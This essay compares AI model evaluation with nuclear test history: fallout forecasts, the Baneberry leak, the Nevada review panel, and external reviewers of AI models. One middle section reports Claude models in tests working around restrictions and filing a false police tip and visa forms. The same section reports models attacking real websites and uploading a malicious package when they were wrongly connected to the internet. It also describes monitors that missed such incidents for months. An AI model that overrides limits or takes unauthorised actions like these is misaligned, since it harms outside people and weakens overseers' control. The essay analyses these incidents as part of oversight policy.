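The assumption of a single scale is the weakest part of the calculation. In 2025, models performed at expert level on a written virology test but did not significantly change how many novices finished laboratory work, and no single number can represent both results. The calculation also assumes that there are no false alarms, which Bova and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic. For example, contamination can let a model pass a test without having the ability. The finding that evaluators underestimate danger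 therefore follows partly from the assumptions. The advice about where to put tests is more robust, because it would hold even if some alarms were false.

### Safeguards without proof of danger

Some developers now apply stronger safeguards before they have proof that a model is dangerous. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stronger safeguards than any of its earlier models had needed. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company explained that it had not established that the model had crossed its threshold for help with biological and similar weapons. It added the safeguards because, unlike with earlier models, it could not rule this out. They included filters against a narrow range of dangerous requests and tighter security for the model's weights. Two months later, OpenAI applied its safeguards for High biological capability to a new product without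 definitive evidence that the product had reached that level, according to its *ChatGPT agent System Card* (2025).

The change puts the burden of proof on the developer, who must rule the danger out. Under the older approach, evaluators who didn't look hard found nothing, so a weak test led to fewer safeguards. Now a weak test leaves the danger possible, so the developer needs more safeguards and has a commercial reason to pay for a better test. This partly corrects the incentive to accept a reassuring score.

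Critics can fairly object that this standard will apply to harmless models. Read literally, it applies to every model, since no series of failed tests proves inability, so it doesn't help anyone distinguish between models. It also burdens scientists, among others, whose ordinary questions resemble dangerous ones. The *Singapore Consensus* notes that early safeguards may turn out to be unnecessary or ineffective, but that by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late for safeguards to work.

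Gupta and Reddie (2026) argue in *The LLM Mirage* that rules based on the computing power used to train a model restrict large models that have nothing to do with weapons and miss small specialised ones that do. They add that large companies can absorb the cost of compliance, while small laboratories often cannot. Rules based on evaluations are less likely to misjudge models in this way, because evaluations at least examine what a model does. However, complying with them is more expensive, because ruling out a danger takes far more work than counting computer operations.

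The trial shows how expensive ruling out an effect could be. Suppose a regulator asked a developer to rule out that a model doubles novices' chances of success. If the model made no difference and about 6% of each group succeeded, a trial would need roughly 1,000 participants to have a four in five chance of ruling out a doubling from the main result. That is more than six times the size of the largest public trial so far, and a small company with a harmless model could not afford it.

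The trial found no significant benefit from models of the same period, but this does not show that Anthropic's precautions were unnecessary. The trial could not have ruled out a doubling, and Anthropic had to decide before the trial began. The company also still released the model, so most users lost little.

The harm a false alarm does depends on how the developer responds. If one in 20 of the models that evaluators cannot clear is dangerous, developers will restrict 19 harmless models for each dangerous one. That may be reasonable if the restriction is a filter on a few subjects and it prevents a very large harm. Withholding all 20 models would be much harder to defend.

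A harmless model could pass if developers said in advance how large an effect they need to exclude. Since no trial can establish "no effect at all", the standard could be "no more than double", which a good enough trial can meet. Hong and colleagues' limit of 2.62 would narrowly miss that standard. Choosing the figure beforehand would also guard against a failing that Bova and colleagues describe, in which staff close to a deadline dismiss a real warning as a false alarm and then look for reasons to justify it.

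## Unexpected effects of AI models during testing and after release

A model can act outside the conditions that evaluators set for a controlled test. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and then carry them out. On one of the pages, the Philadelphia police collect tips about unsolved murders. Claude filled in and submitted the form there, indicating that it might have information about one of the cases.

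### Actions on real websites

The false tip became public in October, along with similar cases described in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, accessed data that its owners had restricted or charged for, and bypassed limits on a web-fetching tool. Some of the websites involved belonged to US federal, state and local government agencies. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic attributes most of this behavior to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it cannot complete a task as given.

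Syzov (2026) reports in the Ukrainian article *Anthropic cannot reliably control its AI agents* that Anthropic found these cases in a review that began in July. In a letter to Anthropic published by the Office of Rep. Casar, members of Congress write that the company began reviewing its evaluation transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. OpenAI's disclosure, rather than an internal alert at Anthropic, seems to have prompted the review.

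Anthropic presents the cases as examples and refers to those it has identified "to date", so there may be more. Cross (2026) reports in *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* that Claude sent 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department in May and August, after practice environments failed to load.

Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal. Outsiders cannot easily check this, because the company withheld the names of the organisations, partly at their request. The Philadelphia police, however, said publicly that their records listed the tip as spam and that nobody had forwarded it to them, so it did not damage an investigation. But they learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, more than two months later. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) confirms the date. In a statement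 quoted by Fortune, the police reminded technology companies that unsolved cases "involve real victims, grieving families" and told them to keep their systems from sending false information to the police. The complaint was justified, since Anthropic's own precautions had done nothing to keep the tip from detectives.

The tip required only abilities that Anthropic had foreseen. Such a model is ordinarily able to fill in web forms, and some randomly chosen pages are bound to have forms that real people read. The company also knew that its models sometimes get round restrictions. *Reckless Agentic Behavior* summarises the system card, or published test report, for another model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's monitors had found this behaviour in fewer than 0.01% of that model's responses, which could still mean nearly 100 cases per million. Anthropic's mistake was to accept this known risk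 on live websites, where strangers would bear the consequences.

*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. According to Syzov, access will stay off until Anthropic is confident that it can monitor and control its agents. Like moving the islanders before Bravo, the measure protects outsiders even if the forecasts are wrong. However, it makes the tests less realistic. A model may behave well on practice pages that always work but differently on the real web, where it runs into the kind of obstacles that brought out Claude's persistence.

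### Attacks during security tests

Shevlane and colleagues warned in 2023 that evaluations could themselves cause harm, because they often expose a model to the outside world. For example, people hired to talk to a model could be distressed by it, and a badly managed test of whether a model can spread copies of itself might end with it doing so. They advised evaluators to establish safety procedures.

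Anthropic's more serious incidents came from tests of cyberattack skill, in which isolating the model is an obvious precaution. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests built by the same outside partner. Claude's instructions said that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes the error to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the partner. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four separate runs.

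The evaluators were testing how well the models could attack, so successful attacks were among the results they were looking for, but they were wrong about which systems the attacks would reach. Checking the test's internet connection could have prevented the harm, whereas a better estimate of the models' power would not have, as with Bravo's fallout, which came down outside the planned area.

The misconfiguration does not fully explain the models' behaviour. When Anthropic's researchers edited a transcript to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation, Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, though it acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells the model to carry out an attack. It also points out that the models kept to the exercise, sometimes tried to stop and never tried to hide what they had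 done. These points are good evidence against the fear that the models were pursuing aims of their own. They are less reassuring about security work, where customers may legitimately ask a model to attack their own systems and need it to leave everyone else's alone.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, deliberately left internet access on when it tested Mythos 5, as was its standard practice at the time. The model also ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general releases. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the intended scope of the test and affected real people and organisations. The institute had accepted a known risk, although it presumably did not expect this to happen in about one run in five. Accepting some risk of this kind may be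 justified, because a model without internet access may perform worse than it would for an attacker. The institute no longer allows internet access by default.

Anthropic now uses software that monitors for a model trying to escape a test or unexpectedly obtaining internet access. The software blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. The company also reviewed recent internal tests of unreleased models. It found no case of a model breaking out of Anthropic's own isolation software to reach outside systems, but it did find several other misconfigurations that models had used. None of these harmed an outside system, but they suggest that the partner's mistake was not a one-off.

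### What developers learned after release

A surprise after release may come from a wrong forecast, a test that nobody ran, or a risk that the developer knew about and accepted. Better forecasting would help only in the first case.

*Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (Axios, February 2026) reports that Anthropic ran newly developed evaluations on Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 and found both more open to harmful misuse in some settings where they operate a computer. In some cases the models had knowingly given small amounts of help towards chemical weapons and other serious crimes. Opus 4.5 had been on sale since November 2025, so customers were using it before Anthropic ran these tests. Anthropic judged the overall risk examined in its report to be low but not negligible, and kept both models available.

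That case concerned what the models would do, but an ability can also go unnoticed until someone changes the test. OpenAI's staff, for example, tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's puzzle scores by changing two settings.

Anthropic designed the biological safeguards on its earlier models mostly to stop novices from recreating known biological weapons. But WDBO, a Florida radio station, quotes a report saying that today's models can assist with a range of complex scientific research, and that for these models "the evidence is no longer certain". Anthropic has therefore put much broader restrictions on biological research questions in newer models such as Claude Fable 5. Of these cases, this one comes closest to a wrong forecast, but Anthropic had given its assurance about particular models and may never have expected it to hold for later ones. Hong and colleagues' trial could not have given warning of the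 change, because novices do not do this kind of research.

Safeguards can also differ from what a developer has reported. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a safety report that corrected an earlier one. In a separate lapse on the same platforms, a few contractors gained access to models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, these included Mythos Preview, running without filters that block dangerous biology requests. Anthropic learned of the problem from an outside tip and contained it within 90 minutes. These lapses were failures to test the safeguards, and no evaluation of a model's abilities would have revealed them. A safety case that relies on filters needs evidence that they are switched on, which is much easier to obtain than an upper limit on what a model can do.

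### Undetected incidents and unknown rates

Incident reports include only what somebody noticed, and people often noticed these events late. The table gives the delay until discovery or, if the discovery date is unknown, until Anthropic told the people affected or the public.

| Event | Date | Discovered or reported | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber incident with an early version of Opus 4.6 | January 2026 | August 2026 | about seven months |
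| Earliest of the other three cyber incidents | April 2026 | July 2026 | about three months |
| First visa applications | May 2026 | by 9 October 2026 | up to five months |
| Philadelphia tip | 18 July 2026 | 7 October 2026 | 81 days |

Bravo's commanders, by comparison, took more than a day to recognise that fallout had reached inhabited atolls.

In July, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. It missed a fourth, from January, because it had overlooked a set of transcripts that also had internet access, much as the monitors after Mike had measured fallout on islands but not at sea. Staff found that set in August while gathering material for METR's independent review.

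Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. Anthropic reports that the search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. Finding known incidents again is a sensible check, but with only four, a search that caught half of such incidents would still find them all about one time in 16. All four also came from one partner's tests, so finding them is little evidence of how well the search would recognise other kinds of incident.

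The reports do not give a rate per use either. Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is one in 47,000, while four in 481 million is one in 120 million. The British tests went wrong in about one run in five. The rates differ so widely because the larger searches included many transcripts in which the model had no chance to attack anyone. Opus 4.7's four attacks on one company also count as a single incident. None of the rates applies to a customer using Claude for office work. The rate in the Mythos Preview system card covers only what Anthropic's monitors caught.

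Companies that search hard for incidents will tend to report more of them. OpenAI disclosed six cases of unexpected or concerning behaviour in September, according to Fortune, and Syzov reports that OpenAI's agents worked together to break into websites, including some run by the Australian government. Anthropic may therefore be prominent as much because of its searches and publications as because of its models. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that the October disclosure prompted a White House directive for AI companies to secure their systems, and Cross reports that a White House task force demanded immediate disclosure of unauthorised behaviour. Neither that demand nor the state laws on incident reporting can reveal events that a company has not detected.

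### How the harm compares with the nuclear tests

These AI incidents did far less harm than Bravo, which injured islanders and a fishing crew, and caused no damage comparable to Starfish, which disabled satellites. They involved a discarded tip, unwanted forms and break-ins at several organisations, and no injuries are known.

A record of small harms is only weak evidence that later harms will be small. The Argus tests had also harmed nobody, and they led to no precautions that would have protected satellites from Starfish. But developers can check their predictions against minor incidents, as Ord and colleagues recommend. Before the British tests of Mythos 5, for example, evaluators could have written down how many of the 43 runs they expected to go beyond the intended scope. If they had put the chance at one in a thousand per run, the nine runs that went beyond it would have given them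 good reason to distrust their estimates of more serious incidents.

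## Independent review before a nuclear test or an AI release

On 18 December 1970 the United States exploded a 10-kiloton device called Baneberry 910 feet beneath the Nevada desert. The ground was supposed to contain the radioactive material, but gas and dust burst out and rose to 10,000 feet. According to Brookings, a research institute in Washington, the leak exposed 86 workers at the site. Monitors tracked the material as far as the Canadian border. The government halted testing for months and rebuilt the panel that reviewed each explosion in advance, so results from before and after the reform can be compared.

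### What planners missed about the ground

The fullest account is *Containing Underground Nuclear Explosions*, by the US Office of Technology Assessment (OTA, 1989), which advised Congress on technical questions. An underground explosion vaporises the nearby rock and leaves a cavity full of hot gas, mostly steam. The gas pushes the surrounding rock outward, and when the rock springs back it locks into a compressed shell that holds the gas in.

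Planners relied mainly on depth. Their first rule set the depth in feet at 300 times the cube root of the yield in kilotons. To check the rule, they buried a 1958 test called Blanca at exactly that depth. It leaked, so they added a few hundred feet. By 1989 the multiplier was 400, with a minimum depth of 600 feet. The formula used the largest yield the device could physically produce, an upper bound like the one Ogle wanted at Bikini.

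Baneberry was buried deep enough even by the 1989 rule, which gives 862 feet for 10 kilotons (400 × ∛10). It would have been too shallow only if its maximum yield had been above about 12 kilotons.

Investigators first blamed an undetected water table, which the explosion would have turned to steam. Later analysis discredited that explanation and pointed to waterlogged clay that was too weak to form the compressed shell, a buried step of hard rock that reflected the shock back, and a nearby fault that gave the gas a way out. Brookings says instead that the plug sealing the shaft failed. OTA concedes that the exact cause is still a mystery. If the geological explanation is right, the planners made a structural error, because their rule accounted for the size of the explosion but not the type of ground around it.

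### How the Containment Evaluation Panel worked

OTA says testing stopped for seven months, although it also lists a test on 29 June 1971, little more than six months after the accident. The Atomic Energy Commission used the time to examine its procedures. It already had a Test Evaluation Panel, which had not prevented Baneberry. The commission added members to the panel who knew more about geology and groundwater, and renamed it the Containment Evaluation Panel. The new panel first met in March 1971. One member was Wendell Weart, who had chaired the Baneberry investigation, according to the UNLV Nevada Test Site Oral History Project's *Interview with Wendell D. Weart* (2006).

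By 1989 the panel had a chairman and up to 11 members. Six represented the Livermore and Los Alamos weapons laboratories, the Sandia laboratory, the Defense Nuclear Agency, the US Geological Survey and the Desert Research Institute. The others were specialists in relevant subjects. The panel reported to the Manager of Nevada Operations, the Energy Department official in charge of testing there, who appointed the chairman and approved the members. Its charter called it independent, but several members came from organisations that proposed tests, and all advised the official who wanted the tests to go ahead.

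A laboratory that proposed a test had to satisfy the panel about the geology of the site as well as the depth of the test. It chose a provisional site and asked the Geological Survey for a summary of the rock, water and faults. The Survey looked for features that had caused trouble before, such as clay, hard rock that might reflect the shock, or carbonate rock, which gives off carbon dioxide when heated. The laboratory then drilled the hole, analysed samples and presented its plan to the panel. The Survey's geologists attended to check the laboratory's interpretation. About one drill hole in 25 turned out to be unsuitable for the proposed test.

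The panel did not vote. Each member gave a separate judgement and a grade:

- A for high confidence that the explosion would stay contained
- B for less, but still adequate, confidence
- C for some doubt
- "unable to categorize"

The members used a fixed definition of success, under which monitors would detect no radioactivity outside the test site and no unexpected release inside it. Under their guidelines, they had to ignore cost, schedule and the value of the test.

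The chairman summarised the judgements in a recommendation, which the Manager could overrule. But the Manager had to ask for authority to detonate, and every member's statement and grade went into the permanent record of that request. Up to 1989, no Manager had submitted a plan that received even one C. One test, a joint American and British explosion in 1984, went forward with an "unable to categorize".

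A single C was therefore close to a veto, which gave laboratories a strong reason to fix their plans before the meeting. But it also gave members a reason to give a colleague's test a B despite some private doubt. No one can tell from the grades how often either happened.

### How much of the improvement review explains

The table uses OTA's figures, in curies, a unit of radioactivity. A one-kiloton explosion above ground would release about 10 million.

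| Source of release | Curies |
|---|---|
| Three tests in 1962 (Des Moines, Eel and Platte) | 14,800,000 |
| Baneberry, 1970 | 6,700,000 |
| 26 other major releases, 1958–1970 | 3,800,000 |
| Four containment failures, 1971–1984 | 10,950 |
| Slow seeps from four tests, 1984–1986 | 684 |
| Deliberate venting of ten test tunnels, 1974–1987 | about 36,900 |
| Small releases during drilling and sampling, 108 tests | 5,500 |

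Underground tests released about 25.3 million curies of radioactivity before 1971 and about 54,000 from then until 1988, a fall of more than 99%. OTA calculated that someone who stood at the most contaminated point on the site's boundary for every test after Baneberry would have received as much extra radiation as people get from natural background sources in 32 minutes.

The panel does not account for most of that fall. More than half of the earlier total came from three tests in 1962, when the country was still testing weapons in the open air and had less reason to worry about leaks from underground tests. The 1963 treaty that banned open-air tests also prohibited underground explosions that spread debris across a border, and OTA reports that containment improved afterward. Most releases between the treaty and Baneberry were detectable only within the test site.

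The fairest comparison is therefore between one disaster in 1970 and none in the following 18 years. That is encouraging but could partly be luck. If each test had a one in 200 chance of a large leak, 200 tests would produce no large leak about 37% of the time (0.995²⁰⁰). Programmes also tend to reform after an unusually bad result, and the next results are usually better whether or not the reform works.

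Of more than 200 tests, four leaked that the panel had expected not to. The panel had given these four only grades from the top two, and had given two of them, Camphor and Riola, only the top grade. A failure rate under 2% is consistent with high confidence, but the grades were little help in predicting which tests would fail.

The panel also rejected the first site for the Riola test, so the laboratory moved it. At the new location, in 1980, the device produced only a small fraction of its expected yield, a plug failed, and radioactivity escaped beyond the test site. Planning for the largest possible yield does not protect against a danger that comes with a small one. OTA notes that low-yield tests in drill holes were generally more likely to leak.

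Before the Diagonal Line test in 1971, the panel members thought carbon dioxide from the rock would probably cause a slow leak, too weak to detect outside the site. Officials judged the test worth the risk, and the leak was detectable outside the site. The panel had identified the right mechanism but underestimated the size of the leak, which is a parameter error. Nobody tested in that area again.

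Midas Myth, a tunnel test in 1984, showed that the whole panel could miss the same hazard. All nine members gave the test an A. Three hours after the explosion, the ground above the tunnel collapsed and formed a crater, injuring several people, one of whom later died of complications. No radioactivity escaped, so the test counts as a success under the panel's definition. Tests of the same yield and depth in nearby drill holes had sometimes produced such craters, but no tunnel test ever had, so nobody had analyzed the possibility.

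Review probably made a real difference after 1970, mainly by making someone examine the ground before every test for the features that had caused earlier failures. It was much worse at finding dangers that had not yet caused a failure.

### Who reviews AI models before release

An AI company's own staff review its evaluations, and its leaders then decide whether to release the model. Outside evaluators have gained much better access in 2026, mostly because companies have chosen to give it.

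Anthropic has publicly gone furthest in allowing independent review. In October it gave six people from METR workspace, company equipment and roughly the same access as an employee (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026; EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). METR will publish its risk assessments. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions, although EconoTimes adds that the company can require the removal of certain sensitive findings. SecureBio also evaluates Anthropic's models.

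The consulting firm Accenture is another of Anthropic's evaluators. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic wants evaluators to hold no shares in the company they examine, but that Anthropic itself pays Accenture and acknowledges that pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture also earns money by helping other businesses adopt AI, so it has an interest in the industry's success as well as in Anthropic as a client.

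The federal government has its own arrangement, which is voluntary. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) summarises an order President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, which calls for a framework under which companies can let the government test their most advanced models. The tests are classified and assess the models' skill at cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are advanced enough to count, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The government can have a model for up to 30 days before the developer releases it to "trusted partners", who get it ahead of the public. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* quotes a clause ruling out any mandatory licence. The White House said that overseeing models would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation", according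 to the law firm King & Spalding.

In September six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a further set of voluntary commitments, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). It covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

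Three states have passed laws that go beyond voluntary promises. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires published safety frameworks, protection for whistleblowers, and incident reports within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to report critical incidents within 72 hours and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, November 2026). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028 (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, July 2026).

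An annual audit is better suited to reviewing a company's procedures than its models. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra by November, so customers might start and stop using several models between audits.

### Cases in which outsiders changed a result

METR's review of Anthropic led to a correction while the company was still gathering material for it. Anthropic's own staff found the fourth cyber incident during that work, which they were doing because an outside organization was going to review the material.

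The government has changed release decisions more forcefully. Ten days after the June order, it directed Anthropic to halt foreign use of its Mythos and Fable models. *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026) treats the episode as evidence that the country needs a more stable system of regulation. According to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), the Commerce Department used export controls to force the company to withdraw the models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Conner calls the result a licensing system in practice, despite the order's disclaimer.

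These interventions show that outsiders can delay a model's release, but they are weak evidence that review finds dangers developers miss. To judge that, we would need to know what the officials found and whether the company already knew it.

### The panel and AI reviewers compared

The table sets the Nevada panel beside the two AI arrangements with the most detailed published terms.

| | Containment Evaluation Panel | METR at Anthropic | Federal framework |
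|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Containment plan, rock samples and geological data for every test | Roughly an employee's | The model itself |
| Time before the event | Before anyone requested authority to fire | Continuous, including during training | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners |
| Power to delay | Advice only, but no plan with a C went forward | Advice only; company leaders decide | None under the order; the government has used export controls |
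| Recorded dissent | Each member's grade and statement, attached to the request | METR's own published assessments | No published procedure |
| Publication | Internal record; some tests never announced | Yes, with some redactions | Framework unpublished |

METR is better placed than the panel was on both access and publication. Six people who can watch a model in training and talk to the staff should be able to notice things that a laboratory would not have put in a presentation. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models, cautions in EconoTimes that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

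The Nevada panel had the stronger procedure for dissent. A Manager who wanted to override a doubtful member had to do so in a document that went to a superior. The people who doubted the fallout forecast in 1953, before Bravo, had no such procedure, and the warning before Baker did not have to reach whoever approved the clean-up. METR can publish its disagreement, but Anthropic acknowledges that no standards yet exist for how embedded evaluators should report their findings. A developer could adopt the Nevada rule with little effort by attaching each reviewer's grade to the document that its leaders sign before a release.

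It would also need the panel's other advantage, a definition of failure that everyone accepts beforehand. A monitor can check "no radioactivity detectable off-site" within days. A reviewer who grades a model A for safety needs an equally plain statement of what would prove the grade wrong.

### Anthropic's voluntary delays

A company can also give reviewers time by slowing itself down. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model (Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). The delay will last at least six weeks, from November to January. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic wanted better security for the model's weights and better alignment, and that no incident had prompted the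 delay. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic will also, as an experiment, wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research to make future models more capable.

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project estimates that the 14-day wait will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because the rest of Anthropic's research continues (Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. If the wait stayed in force throughout the period of fastest progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office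 work by about four weeks.

In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) get a similar answer, that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days. But they used the AI Futures Project's own calculation, so their agreement adds little evidence.

Both estimates measure how much later powerful AI would arrive, but delaying it was not the main purpose of the six weeks. If Anthropic uses the time to make its weights much harder to steal, the six weeks will have been worthwhile even if they delay powerful AI by only two days. The embedded evaluators could check in January whether security had improved. The 14-day wait is harder to defend as time for review, because one of Anthropic's cyber incidents went unnoticed for about seven months.

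After Baneberry, the Atomic Energy Commission stopped testing at every laboratory at once, so none fell behind the others. Anthropic stopped one part of its work while its competitors continued. OpenAI had earlier paused training for two weeks, but only after its models broke into Hugging Face (Kahn, 2026). Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, welcomed such pauses in Fortune (2026) but asked for "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" and said serious preventative controls still seemed to be missing.

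### Objections to mandatory review

Amodei now wants a law that requires testing by government agencies or licensed outsiders and lets the government block a dangerous model. The investor David Sacks has derided the idea as a "DMV for AI", after the American offices that license drivers. Kahn replies that many industries thrive under safety regulation. Still, Hayes, Jolson and colleagues warn in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* that even the voluntary 30 days could hold up customers who depend on new models. Delay also postpones defensive uses, such as finding software flaws before attackers do. The expense of testing will matter little to a company that can invest $1 billion in evaluation, but it might burden a small one, which is a good argument for a revenue threshold like New York's.

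Secrecy is a more serious problem with the present federal system. Conner points out that the government has not published its framework and that outsiders do not know which models it covers. Heath (2026), in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, objects that the order rests on broad executive discretion and bypasses ordinary rulemaking. Some secrecy is justified, because a detailed account of a model's dangerous abilities could help an attacker. But secrecy also has drawbacks, as the nuclear programme shows. By 1989 the programme's radioactive leaks were tiny, yet OTA's foreword reports that secrecy was feeding public fears about undetected releases. For decades, outsiders had also been unable to check LA-602's reassuring argument.

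Reviewers can also share the developers' blind spots. Midas Myth received nine top grades from people who knew the same history of tunnel tests. Evaluators who learned their methods at AI companies, or from the same research papers, may overlook the same path to harm as the developers. Recruiting reviewers from other disciplines after Baneberry improved assessments of the ground but did not help with Midas Myth.

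The hardest objection to answer is that independent review can give false assurance. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, considers a system in which a company must halt development if outside auditors find its safety case unconvincing. He argues that nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable of serious harm is safe. Auditors would have to rely on unprincipled judgement while under heavy pressure to approve, and companies would continue as before "but now with a stamp of approval". He adds that blocking a release does nothing about dangers that arise before release, such as the theft of research.

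A safety case for a very capable model would rest on judgement, as Westover says, but so did the panel's grades. OTA admits that for the first decade of underground testing nobody could explain why explosions stayed contained. The panel could still learn from experience because there were about a dozen tests a year and failures were visible and usually small. An AI auditor would get such feedback on minor incidents but none on catastrophes. Lifland, who belongs to the same group as Westover, nevertheless supports mandatory testing, embedded evaluators and a government power to block models. He expects "many huge problems" with that power but prefers it to trusting companies to weigh the public's risks against their own benefits. His group's main proposal is to cap the computing power companies use for AI research, which would work even if the auditors were wrong.

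Lawmakers can at least keep companies legally responsible after an approval. In a passage quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei argues that complying with safety law should not protect a company from liability for harm it causes through carelessness. Mowshowitz, a frequent critic of Anthropic, agrees. A company that could still lose in court after passing an audit would have a reason to keep looking for problems the auditors had missed.

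## How far the comparison between weapons tests and AI evaluation holds

The Nevada panel's grading rule was made for underground nuclear tests. Its results there are useful evidence of whether it would work as well for AI models only if the two cases share the cause that matters. The comparison between bombs and AI has to be checked separately for each question, as do comparisons between one weapons test and another. The Argus tests, for example, were a fairly good guide to how many electrons Starfish would trap but a bad guide to how long the electrons would stay trapped.

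### How scholars have used nuclear history

Writers on AI policy often draw on nuclear history. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 English-language works that explicitly use nuclear history or policy to discuss AI risk or governance. Hatz found them by searching journal databases, preprints and the web, then checking the reference lists of the works found. The review excludes works that barely engaged with a nuclear case, made no recommendations about AI, or only proposed applying existing law to particular uses of AI.

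The 43 works fall into four groups, on the early years of atomic energy, international security, international institutions, and domestic safety regulation. None of the groups is about how well anyone predicted a test's effects, so there is less scholarship on that comparison than the total suggests.

Some of the works borrow concepts, including one that adapts mutual assured destruction to rival powers that could each sabotage the other's AI. Others describe mistakes to avoid, such as the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal for international control of atomic energy. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. A few cite such plans to show that governments have seriously considered very ambitious measures before.

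The same works raise many objections to the comparison. AI is software, which inspectors can't track as they track uranium. It develops faster than nuclear technology did, private companies lead the work, and governments do not agree about its danger as they did about nuclear weapons after Hiroshima. Nobody can know what a different decision in the past would have led to. Hatz replies that the comparison can be useful without close similarity, and that it is worth learning why a nuclear policy would fail for AI.

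This defends nuclear history well as a source of ideas, but less well as a basis for prediction. The surprise of Bravo's designers is a reason to expect AI evaluators to be surprised only if the same cause applies to both groups. The 43 works also don't show how much support the analogy has, because the selection criteria would have excluded a critic who called it useless and recommended nothing.

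### The case for the comparison

*Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) suggests a shared reason: in the Bravo test, outstanding scientists "failed to anticipate a deadly possibility latent in nature". Nielsen, a physicist who once worked at Los Alamos, sees the same problem in asbestos, leaded petrol and the gases that damaged the ozone layer, all introduced by people who meant well. He argues that advanced AI could uncover such possibilities ten or a hundred times faster than people have, while defences would still depend on institutions that change slowly.

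If Nielsen is right, the danger comes from the thing under study and not from careless experts, so more careful experts will not remove it. AI developers are in a similar position to Bravo's designers, because training gives models abilities that nobody planned. Bravo's forecasters also missed the fallout from the top of the cloud as completely as its designers had missed the effect of the lithium, a second example that Nielsen doesn't use.

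Nielsen chose examples that went badly, though he also says he is glad that the physicists got the nitrogen calculation right. His argument gives evaluators little to act on, because they can test whether a model helps with a known weapon but not with one that nobody has imagined. Nielsen accepts this and puts more hope in defences outside the model. He points out that people made fire safer by changing building materials and inspecting buildings, not by redesigning matches. By 2014, the United States was spending more than $300 billion a year on fire safety.

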